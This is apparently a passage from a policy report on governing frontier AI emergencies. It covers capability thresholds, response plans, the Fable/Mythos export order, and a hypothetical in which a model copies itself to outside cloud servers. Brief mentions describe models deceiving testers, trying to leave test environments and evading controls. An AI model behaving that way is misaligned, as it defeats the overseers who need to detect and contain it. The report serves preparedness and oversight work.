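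The companies also need different amounts of evidence before they act. OpenAI tightened its controls on August 7, when it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that the model had reached it, so a company that waited for a firm conclusion would have acted 25 days later. Google's alert serves a similar purpose, but its framework doesn't give a figure for the safety margin. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI's framework doesn't describe its capability tests in detail, which also makes OpenAI's method hard to check from outside.

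Anthropic restricted Mythos in April because of its hacking ability. But outsiders cannot predict such a decision from the thresholds in Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic's and Google's thresholds are more similar for biological weapons. Anthropic has one threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon, and another for helping a well-funded team develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Google's critical level covers help to people with low to medium resources. A model that could replace a rare specialist on a team with millions of dollars, but did little to help amateurs, might cross Anthropic's second threshold without crossing Google's.

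A difference in one number can also change which systems a threshold covers. Anthropic and Google both have a threshold for AI that can do all the work of their AI researchers. Anthropic's applies if the AI costs up to five times as much as the staff, while Google's applies only if the costs are roughly comparable. A system that did the work at four times the cost of the staff would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's.

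### Abilities that come from outside the model

Even if every institution used the same computing threshold, it would miss some dangerous systems. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that rules based on a model's own abilities become less effective as people find more ways to improve its performance after training. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, and the rest work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization.

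Current rules mostly assume that training determines what a model can do, so a developer can find the dangerous abilities before release. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways in which this fails:

- **More computation in use.** A user can let a model work longer or try many answers. One such technique let a small version of Alibaba's Qwen model perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
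- **Better tools.** Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first AI agent of its kind to find a previously unknown, exploitable software flaw.
- **Restricted assets.** A government could give a model secret data on software flaws or pathogens that the developer never had. Specialized data can sometimes improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation.

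Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the American threshold. A customer connects it to a debugger, runs it 1,000 times on each problem and keeps the best answers. The combined system may find flaws that the model would miss in a single attempt, but the model's training compute is still 5 × 10^25 operations.

Capability thresholds are also weaker because a developer can't test a model with every tool that customers will later build. OpenAI describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", and an evaluator who tested it without them might have placed it below the threshold.

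One objection is that the underlying model still limits what any tool can achieve. Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the most impressive systems use models at or near the frontier, and they want to add to model-level rules rather than replace them. Their claim that larger training runs now account for less of the progress also relies on research from 2025, which is old for this field. A computing threshold therefore remains an easy way to choose which developers to examine first, but low training compute is poor evidence that a model is safe.

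According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to use a different common measure, perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it would identify strong models trained with unusually little computation. It would miss most of what users add after training, and OpenAI has not said where the first cutoff should be.

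### What happens when nobody knows where the danger begins

Mengesha argues that uncertainty about thresholds discourages companies from paying for precautions, and cites experiments on climate change as evidence. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) divided 500 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member €0.05, but each member lost €15 unless the group bought enough chips to reach a threshold.

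The students first announced non-binding pledges and then made their contributions. Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. The others knew only a range around 150, and the computer picked the exact number at random after they had contributed.

| Threshold | Result for the ten groups | Students who gave what they had pledged or more |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Eight avoided the loss | 98% |
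| 145 to 155 | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One cut its risk by 7%, and the others not at all | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed when the range grew from 10 chips to 20. Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a change at a range of 15.8 chips, which is the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 net cost of an expensive chip. Each expensive chip cost €1 and earned its buyer €0.05.

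A simpler game shows why. Ten players each lose 30 unless their combined contributions reach a threshold, and each unit contributed costs 1. If the threshold is known to be 150, giving 15 each is stable. A player who gave 14 would save 1 but lose 30, and one who gave 16 would waste 1. Giving nothing is also stable, because no player would spend 150 alone to save 30, so the players still have to trust one another.

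Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each extra unit raises the chance of success by one percentage point. That saves the giver 1 percent of 30, or 0.30, on average, but costs 1, so nobody gives, even though each unit would save the group 3. If all ten gave 20, each would be better off by 10 than if nobody gave.

There are two ways to make cooperation stable in this game. One is to learn more about the threshold. If the players knew it was between 140 and 160, each unit in that range would be worth 1.50 to its giver, and it would be stable for everyone to give 16. The other is to penalize players who give too little. If the range stayed wide, a fine of more than 0.70 for each unit short of 20 would make it stable for everyone to give 20.

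The experiment supports Mengesha's main point but not all of the explanation. Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain, but Barrett and Dannenberg report that uncertainty about the consequences makes no difference. Mengesha also blames uncertainty about what others will do, and therefore wants institutions to share their plans. The students in the experiment shared their plans, but when the range was wide, most of them did not do what they had said they would. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that large uncertainty calls for enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the treaty that protects the ozone layer. On this point, the experiment supports a statute over voluntary interfaces.

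Developers already face a similar problem. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It reasoned that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Google likewise considers whether rivals' public models are equally capable and less well protected when deciding whether its own safeguards are adequate.

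The analogy has limits. Contributions in the game add up, so one generous player can make up for a stingy one. But if one company releases a model that helps people build biological weapons, its rivals' precautions will do little good. The players also share the loss equally, whereas a careless developer might keep its profits while strangers suffer most of the harm. Both differences make cooperation harder for developers than for the students. But the leading developers are few, deal with one another for years and answer to governments that can punish them, while the students played for real only once.

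The game's threshold is also a fact about the world, while regulators choose theirs. If every government adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations, nobody would know more about where the danger begins. Agreement would make it easier to see which company was falling short, but narrowing the range of where danger might begin takes better tests and more experience.

### The nuclear event scale

Mengesha offers the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale as a model. It runs from 1 to 7, with 0 for events that don't matter for safety. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Three Mile Island was a 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were both 7s.

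An event's rating on the scale depends on harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers inside a plant, and the failure of safety layers even when nobody gets hurt. The last criterion would be especially useful for AI because it could place the break-in at Hugging Face well above a case in which an agent tried to leave its test environment and the first control stopped it, although neither injured anyone. The American agencies' October practices still lack such a common scale.

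Even with a mature scale, officials can take time to reach the right rating. Japan rated the Fukushima nuclear accident a 5 after one week and raised it to a 7 after about a month. An AI scale would need provisional ratings too, and officials should not wait for a final rating before they respond.

The precedent has two other weaknesses. Unlike a release of radioactivity, a model's deception of its testers has no agreed unit of measurement. And because the nuclear scale rates events, an AI version would help institutions compare incidents but would not help a developer determine when an unreleased model had become too dangerous.

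### An agreed standard or a legal definition

Developers can revise their own thresholds quickly. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February and had updated it four more times by July 8, and three of those updates changed how it defines or applies a capability threshold. Under the July update, AI that does much of the research would not cross the threshold for automated research if overall progress stayed steady because other sources of progress were slowing. A legislature could hardly have settled such a detail in a few months. A standard that several companies, evaluators and governments had to approve would change more slowly than Anthropic's policy, but probably still faster than a statute.

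Quick revision is risky when the company revising a threshold is also the one it restrains, because a developer whose model is about to cross a threshold has a reason to conclude that the threshold was badly set. Some revisions are clearly necessary, though. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concluded, after the Hugging Face incident and the early results on Astra, that the company needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. Outsiders could judge such changes more easily if somebody other than the developer had to approve them.

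A statute offers much more legal certainty. A court can decide whether a company used 10^26 operations or earned $500 million, but it would struggle to decide whether a model added expected harm "at severe scale". Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective judgment.

The state laws combine the two approaches poorly. GovAI notes that developers' frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. But the states adopted only the practice of having a framework, without any particular capability threshold, so each developer still sets its own.

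A better combination would have the statute define which developers it covers, by size and spending, and require them to report test results on a common scale. A standards body that included independent evaluators would maintain the scale, and the regulator would approve each new version. The statute would specify that each test is governed by the version in force on the date of the test, so a court would know which definition to use.

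The scale could build on a suggestion from Goemans and colleagues to ask what an attacker with given resources could get from a model in a given time. One level might mean that five ordinary programmers with $100,000 and a month could use the model to break into a well-defended water utility. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could all test for that level and report comparable results, even if they chose different safeguards. The body would publish the definition but keep the exact tasks secret, so developers could not train their models to do well or badly on them.

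A common scale is a more realistic aim than the same limits for every institution. Mengesha similarly argues that coordination in general requires compatible procedures but not identical ones. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually judge developers' safety arguments, and wants countries to harmonize their standards of evidence. CAISI and the developers could start on a common scale without waiting for Congress, but they would need a statute to stop a developer from leaving once its results became embarrassing.

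## Whether responses can be agreed in advance, and who may order them

A common scale would help institutions agree that a model had become dangerous, but they would still have to decide what to do about it. An if-then commitment settles that beforehand. For the model that can break into water utilities, a complete commitment might have these parts:

- **Trigger:** two independent tests show that the model can enter a well-defended utility's control system without human help.
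- **Action:** within four hours, the developer limits the model to a small research team and warns CISA.
- **Person responsible:** the head of safety gives the order, or a named deputy if the head is unavailable.
- **Resources:** engineers are on call at night, and everyone else has an older model to work with.
- **Proof:** the developer sends its access logs to an outside evaluator the next day.

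The last two parts are easy to forget. Without the older model, keeping the promise would stop much of the company's work, so the head of safety would face pressure to find a reason not to act. Outsiders would need the logs to tell whether the engineers had stopped.

Agreeing on responses beforehand saves hours of argument and helps everyone else prepare. A utility that expects CISA's call can keep someone on duty who knows how to run the pumps by hand. Mengesha wants institutions to share the reasoning behind their plans as well as the triggers, which would help others predict what they would do in a situation no plan covers.

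A developer can still deny that its model met the trigger, or drop the promise when a rival refuses to make the same one. Conditional promises can even weaken precautions. Anthropic's policy was public and conditional, as Mengesha recommends, but Mengesha notes that it allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another company passed a capability threshold without them.

### A registry of response plans

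Mengesha's Scenario Response Registry would collect such commitments from everyone who might have to act. An independent technical panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan with a public authority, stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what money or staff they had set aside. The plans would share a format and carry a date, so nobody could quietly rewrite one after a crisis. The list of scenarios could be public while the plans stayed confidential.

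The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Suppose a developer's plan for stolen model weights relies on a cloud company closing the thief's account within an hour, but the cloud company plans to wait for a court order, which takes two days. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they would give the thief 47 more hours to use the model than the developer expected. The two companies could fix this with a contract, and probably would want to, since neither gains from the theft.

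Plans that cost a company money are harder to enforce. Mengesha suggests that companies post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bond would have to be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping a promise would cost a developer $50 million in lost sales, and that the authority would notice a broken promise half the time. With a $60 million bond, breaking the promise would cost the developer only $30 million on average, which is less than keeping it. The bond would have to exceed $100 million to make breaking the promise more expensive.

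Few companies would volunteer to risk that much. Mengesha would reward good plans with benefits such as access to publicly funded computing power and lighter regulation. But lighter regulation is an incentive only where a regulator already has rules to relax. The registry could still start as a voluntary scheme for finding gaps between plans.

### An early-warning system in two layers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a two-layer system for models that developers use internally. It borrows from banking regulation, where regulators before 2008 gave too little attention to dangers building up across many banks at once. One layer would send warnings to people who can respond, and the other would increase precautions as models became riskier.

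A warning would start with whoever found the problem, such as a developer's testers, an outside researcher or CAISI. The finder would fill out a standard report on a dangerous capability, a sign of loss of control, a security breach, or a hidden fault in a model's training. A government coordinator would judge how serious the problem was and whether other developers might have it too, then send the report to one of four specialist groups: hacking, biology and chemistry, loss of control, or theft and sabotage.

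Each group would already have a playbook. In the water utility example, the hacking group would be responsible for sending the warning. Developers' employees could serve in a group temporarily, but would step aside when the group handled a report from their own company.

The second layer would use three scores to set precautions. The main one estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

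Compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models. A model with 100 units of training compute, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.1 would score 8. If the developer connected it to many more systems and its reach rose to 0.5, its score would rise to 40, and the developer would have to add precautions such as stricter network isolation or more frequent audits.

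Another score counts hours of adversarial testing, giving more weight to independent testers and deeper access. If testers are equally independent, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour with the public interface. These access weights are placeholders until a pilot can test them. The third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

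Multiplying by reach would give a powerful model sealed inside a laboratory a score close to zero, although the proposal sets a small minimum. If that model discovered how to break a widely used code, the discovery would be dangerous even if the model never left the laboratory. The main score would not reflect this danger, so the reports in the first layer would have to cover it.

Under the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, would receive the reports and CAISI would evaluate them. Neither can currently require a developer to report. But BIS can restrict a developer's products, as it did in June 2026, so a company might hesitate to volunteer bad news to an agency that could take its best model off the market.

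### The order that shut down Fable and Mythos

In a letter Anthropic received on June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national unlicensed access to two models it had released days earlier. Fable 5 was available to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was available to a smaller group. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

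Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had given only verbal evidence of one narrow way around Fable's safeguards, asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws, and said other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases.

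David Sacks, giving the government's side, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the bypass could help make a working cyberweapon (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

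The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. Anthropic's account is more specific, but the company had a lot of money at stake. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive on one reading, because officials who fear that a dangerous ability is spreading abroad should stop the spread first and settle the technical argument later. That is a good reason for a short suspension, but a weaker one for a suspension that lasted more than two weeks without a set procedure for settling the argument.

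The legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company immediately, without the usual public rule-making. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners from every country. It also questions whether prompting a model counts as exporting it, since the user never receives its weights or code. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible but notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

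R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. The objection is weak in this case, because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and shut them off the same evening. It would be much stronger for a model that people had already downloaded.

The government lifted the controls in stages. By June 27 it had let approved organizations and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the rest on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic added filters to block more hacking requests, with some routine coding tasks going to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government access to future models before release.

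Some of this response was ready beforehand. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with American and British officials before the launch, it could switch the models off quickly, and it had an older model for customers to use. But nobody had agreed how serious a bypass had to be before the model came off the market, what evidence the government should provide, or what would allow the model to return. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, who may have included some of the people best able to fix the problem.

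The first phase of the early-warning proposal is limited to internal models, so it would not have covered Fable. A registry could have helped more, because Anthropic might have filed a plan to respond to a serious bypass by blocking the affected kind of request and sending it to Opus 4.8, which is roughly what it eventually did. If officials had accepted that plan in advance, most customers could probably have kept using Fable while engineers worked on the filters. The government could also have used the registry to see which defenders relied on Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. Anthropic and the government would still have needed someone to decide whether this bypass was serious.

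In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Bailey (2026) suggests a "response ladder" that attaches a set action to each level of severity. A minor bypass might require a fix within a week, and a severe one an immediate suspension. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun work on a way to score bypasses, which could be used to define the levels. But if the companies wrote the whole scale, they might set the threshold for "severe" too high, so CAISI should at least have to approve the scale.

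### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

The second test began with a warning from the developers. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted officials about what to disclose and when.

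The government had published its own warnings on December 2. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA, acting alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. These statements could both be true, since a serious threat need not be immediate or widespread, but a bank's security chief who read only one might have misjudged how fast to act. Standard wording for each level of severity would have prevented this with little effort.

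The most important part of the response already existed. NIST had published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Those standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses, so officials could tell people what to switch to. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch several years later, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

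The rules for secrecy seem less settled. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that the companies restricted access to the research. They also will not publish their methods. This secrecy is sensible while the weaknesses remain in use. But the companies will not give exact discovery dates either, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they told the government or how long officials waited before warning the public.

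The companies appear to have reported voluntarily, and officials seem to have relied on persuasion afterward. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. They cooperated closely with the government on disclosure, where their interests were similar, but a request to stop valuable research was harder to accept.

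A separate set of findings went through a more open process. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which some of the new post-quantum standards depend on. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that the papers' main attack did not break those standards but would probably improve. NIST said on December 3 that it remained confident in the standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the papers were separate from the unpublished weaknesses, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

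Outsiders could therefore check the lattice results within days, without anyone ordering them to. It would be dangerous to be as open about weaknesses in codes that people still use, but a similar panel could review those confidentially. Such a review would be especially useful because the NSA collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, so it might gain from a weakness that others have not fixed. A plan agreed in advance could set a date by which the government must warn the public unless an independent reviewer approves a delay.

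The early-warning proposal fits this case much better than it fits the Fable dispute. The coordinator would have learned from two companies' reports of similar discoveries that others might soon make them too, and the hacking group would have had a playbook for disclosure. Filed plans could also have specified when to tell allied governments, whose citizens use the same codes. In December, everyone broadly wanted the same result, so a voluntary system with these parts would probably have worked.

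### Emergency powers in California and Washington

When interests conflict, someone may have to order a response. On November 18, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended letting the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. Developers would have to prepare verified procedures for containing their models and shutting them down. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement.

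The shutdown procedures, a form of compulsory if-then commitment, are the most useful part of the plan. An order to stop a model is of little use if the developer doesn't know which of its systems are running copies. The procedures are only recommendations, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

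Members of Congress put forward their own proposals in the same week. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* warns that the California and federal proposals would allow emergency shutdowns but leave the triggers undefined. The trigger in Amodei's November outline, an "unacceptable risk", is also vague. An official could not use it in an emergency to judge whether the evidence was strong enough. ARI's August plan is still more precise about how long an order lasts and who reviews it.

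| | Trigger | Who gives the order | How long it lasts | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order of June 2026 | Not published | Secretary of Commerce | Until withdrawn, after 18 days | None by other departments; a lawsuit followed |
| California's recommendations | An emergency | The state, with no official named in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement |
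| ARI's plan | Severe harm that is present or imminent | A few senior federal officials | 72 hours, or longer if the government goes to court | A court must find substantial evidence |

Under ARI's plan, the government would have had to take the Fable order to court by the evening of June 15 and present more than a verbal description of the problem. A judge could have extended the suspension if the government's evidence was as serious as Sacks claimed, but the order would probably have ended much sooner if Anthropic's account was accurate.

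No trigger can remove judgment entirely. A precise trigger, such as a model copying itself to a computer outside its developer's control, is quick to apply but will miss dangers that nobody listed. Broader wording would cover more of them but is easier to abuse. A legislature could use both by letting one official act at once when a listed event occurs and requiring a second official to agree when the danger is new. Getting that agreement might take an hour or so, which would be too long in a few cases, but it would stop some bad orders.

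If a state could order a shutdown, California could shut down a model that hospitals in Ohio or federal agencies were using, without knowing what depended on it. The state should therefore have to notify the federal government and major users as it acts, but it should not have to wait for their permission, because a federal government that opposed the order could then delay it indefinitely.

### How emergency powers could be abused

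An official could use an emergency power to punish a company or help its rivals. The Fable case shows why people worry about this. The administration had already tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Rozenshtein reports that the administration had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove that Lutnick acted out of hostility, and the government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model that month. But without published reasons, the government could not easily disprove the suspicion.

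Officials can also use an emergency to gain concessions. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised early access to future models, which closely resembles what the June executive order calls voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that order. These arrangements may well improve safety, but a company that shares its models because it fears another letter is not really volunteering, and it cannot ask a court to review a threat that officials have not carried out.

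Chatham House recommends that governments prepare emergency powers with triggers defined in advance, limits set by judges, and strict transparency. It would let officials demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions on a system. The Fable case suggests some more specific protections:

- The official gives the developer the evidence in writing when issuing the order, or shows it to people with security clearance if it is secret.
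- The order covers every model with the same dangerous ability, or explains why it does not.
- The developer's safety staff and a short list of defenders keep their access unless they are part of the danger.
- The order states what the developer must do to end it, and cannot demand unrelated concessions.
- The government publishes its reasons once doing so is safe.

The rule about similar models would probably do the most to prevent favoritism. Bailey points out that weaker models on the market since October 2025 had the same vulnerability. Under the rule, officials would have had to restrict those models too or explain what made Fable more dangerous. They could have had a good explanation, because a stronger model may do far more with the same bypass.

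Too many safeguards could make officials afraid to act. An official who must prove an imminent catastrophe before stopping a model may wait until it is too late. The best answer is to keep orders short, since a mistaken halt of three days does far less damage than one of three weeks, and a court can reasonably accept weaker evidence for the shorter halt. The law could also protect officials who act in good faith on a credible warning, and require a review of serious warnings that led to no order, so that officials face criticism for failing to act as well as for acting.

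### Red lines and the 2008 financial crisis

Governments could also agree on responses with one another. Chatham House proposes that they agree in advance on "red lines", kinds of AI risk they would treat as unacceptable. If someone crossed one, governments would follow a prepared procedure. For example, evidence that a model had helped design a biological weapon might oblige them to report the threat to one another.

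It also recommends keeping draft agreements ready for a crisis. An American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, existed years before countries were willing to adopt it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Having the text ready sped up the final agreement. But the draft bound nobody until governments adopted it, and Chatham House would let negotiators postpone difficult questions such as enforcement, which might still be unanswered when a two-day AI crisis ended.

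The 2008 financial crisis is a harder test of whether advance agreement can work without legal authority, because the response relied heavily on emergency powers. According to Chatham House, central banks and finance ministries in the United States and Europe coordinated emergency lending, guarantees and bailouts. Even with those powers, the American bailout program required a new law, which Congress passed in October 2008, well into the crisis.

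Governments put much of the international framework in place after the crisis. The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, and governments turned the Financial Stability Forum into a stronger Financial Stability Board. The Basel III rules then raised the capital that banks must hold. The crisis therefore gives little support to the idea that institutions can rely on prior agreement alone.

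Chatham House's account of WannaCry is more favorable to voluntary arrangements. Technical experts in different countries could exchange information outside normal diplomacy without having authority over one another. But they were sharing ways to stop an attack that almost everyone wanted to end, whereas a government asking another country to shut down its leading AI model would face a very different reaction.

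The Basel system offers a possible compromise. An international committee sets the standards, but they bind banks only when national regulators put them into force. Governments could likewise agree on AI red lines and, for each one, name the domestic official who would act and the law that official would use. A government that could not name such a law would know before a crisis that it lacked the legal power to do what it had agreed to.

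## What an institution ready for AI emergencies must be able to do

Emergency powers and response plans are useful only if somebody can use them at night with incomplete information. Working through one emergency helps identify what that would take. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a suitable one, in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, a government can ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers that agency would need.

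Experts in counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness already prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) drew on these fields when they examined how well the US government could detect and respond to AI emergencies, including loss of control.

Suppose it is 2 a.m. on a Saturday in Washington, and the developer is in California. One copy of its model is running in an American cloud company's data center, which also serves several hospitals, and another at a cloud company in Europe.

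### Who notices

The developer has the best chance of noticing an emergency, because it keeps records of what its model does and what leaves its network. But it may not check them in time, as happened with the Medicare breach. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, found that detection depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little checking by independent evaluators.

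The cloud company might notice a new customer renting hundreds of expensive processors, but it usually can't see what the customer is running, and many honest customers behave the same way. Its records would be much more informative if combined with the developer's, which is one reason Somani and colleagues want governments to improve information sharing and the tracking of computing resources.

Anyone who notices an emergency needs to be able to reach a duty officer at any hour. OpenAI's warning in Australia went to an inbox that no one was watching. Keeping one position staffed around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Leave and training raise that to five or six people, so a desk with one duty officer and one technical analyst would need 10 to 12.

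The desk should also track weaker warnings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually in most cases. If the developer had reported a month earlier that this model was trying to get around its controls, the duty officer would have good reason to take Saturday's call more seriously.

### Who confirms

At 2:30 a.m., the duty officer knows only that someone else's computers are running what looks like the developer's model. A thief, a careless employee or the model itself could be responsible. If the developer has given the cloud company a way to recognize the model's files, the company may be able to confirm within an hour that it is the same model. Finding out who put it there could take days.

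A RAND exercise shows how much the cause of an emergency can matter. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions, beginning in spring 2025, in which different groups played the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out.

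The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they thought the United States should prepare for further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If an AI system was spreading by itself, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly.

They also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. Suspending the rented accounts is a similar step in the cloud case, because both a thief and a runaway model should lose access. The institution can therefore act once it confirms that a copy is running where it shouldn't be, and investigate the cause afterward.

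The duty officer should not have to decide whether the event counts as "loss of control". Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the term now appears in California's SB 53 and Europe's Code of Practice, but experts define it differently. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, reserves it for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A copy that the cloud company could easily delete would not qualify, but nobody knows at 2:30 a.m. whether it will be easy to delete.

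Officials can waste a lot of time debating whether an incident is a national crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they debated what they were facing instead of responding to it.

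The European officials also had no reliable way to check what the developer told them about its model. Players in the American exercise wanted the government to be able to analyze an AI system quickly, but many noted that most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies. An institution therefore needs its own analysts who can read a model's logs and explain them to a minister or a general. It also needs permission in advance to see the developer's records, and a secure place to study a captured copy of the model.

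These exercises are better evidence of what officials think they lack than of how they would behave. Only 17 of the 50 players in the American sessions were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The organizers supplied the facts, so the exercises could not reveal practical failures such as an out-of-date emergency phone number. The European exercises were about criminal misuse, so their lessons apply only partly to a model acting on its own.

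### Who leads, and whom the leader consults

In an AI emergency, several American agencies may have a reason to take charge, and each new clue can make a different one look like the natural leader. CISA protects networks, the FBI investigates theft, the NSA tracks foreign hackers, and CAISI knows the most about frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which participants representing different parts of the government received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference.

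It would help if the agency that leads at the start kept the lead for 72 hours unless the president changed it. CISA, advised by CAISI's analysts, would be a sensible choice here because the most urgent job is to reach the companies that run the computers. If the FBI then found a thief, it could investigate the crime without taking over the rest of the response. Another agency might do just as well, as long as everyone knew beforehand which one would lead.

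CISA would need to consult the developer, the cloud companies, government lawyers and the hospitals that use the same data center. The American players wanted to know the wider economic and social effects of emergency measures before taking them. The hospitals might therefore have 30 minutes to explain what would happen to patients if the whole data center went offline. If a full shutdown would endanger patients, CISA could ask the cloud company to suspend only the suspicious account.

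The deadline keeps consultation from turning into a veto. CISA should listen especially closely to the developer, whose engineers know the model best. But the developer has the most to lose from a shutdown, so CISA should also get a second opinion from an analyst who doesn't work for the developer.

### Reaching the cloud companies

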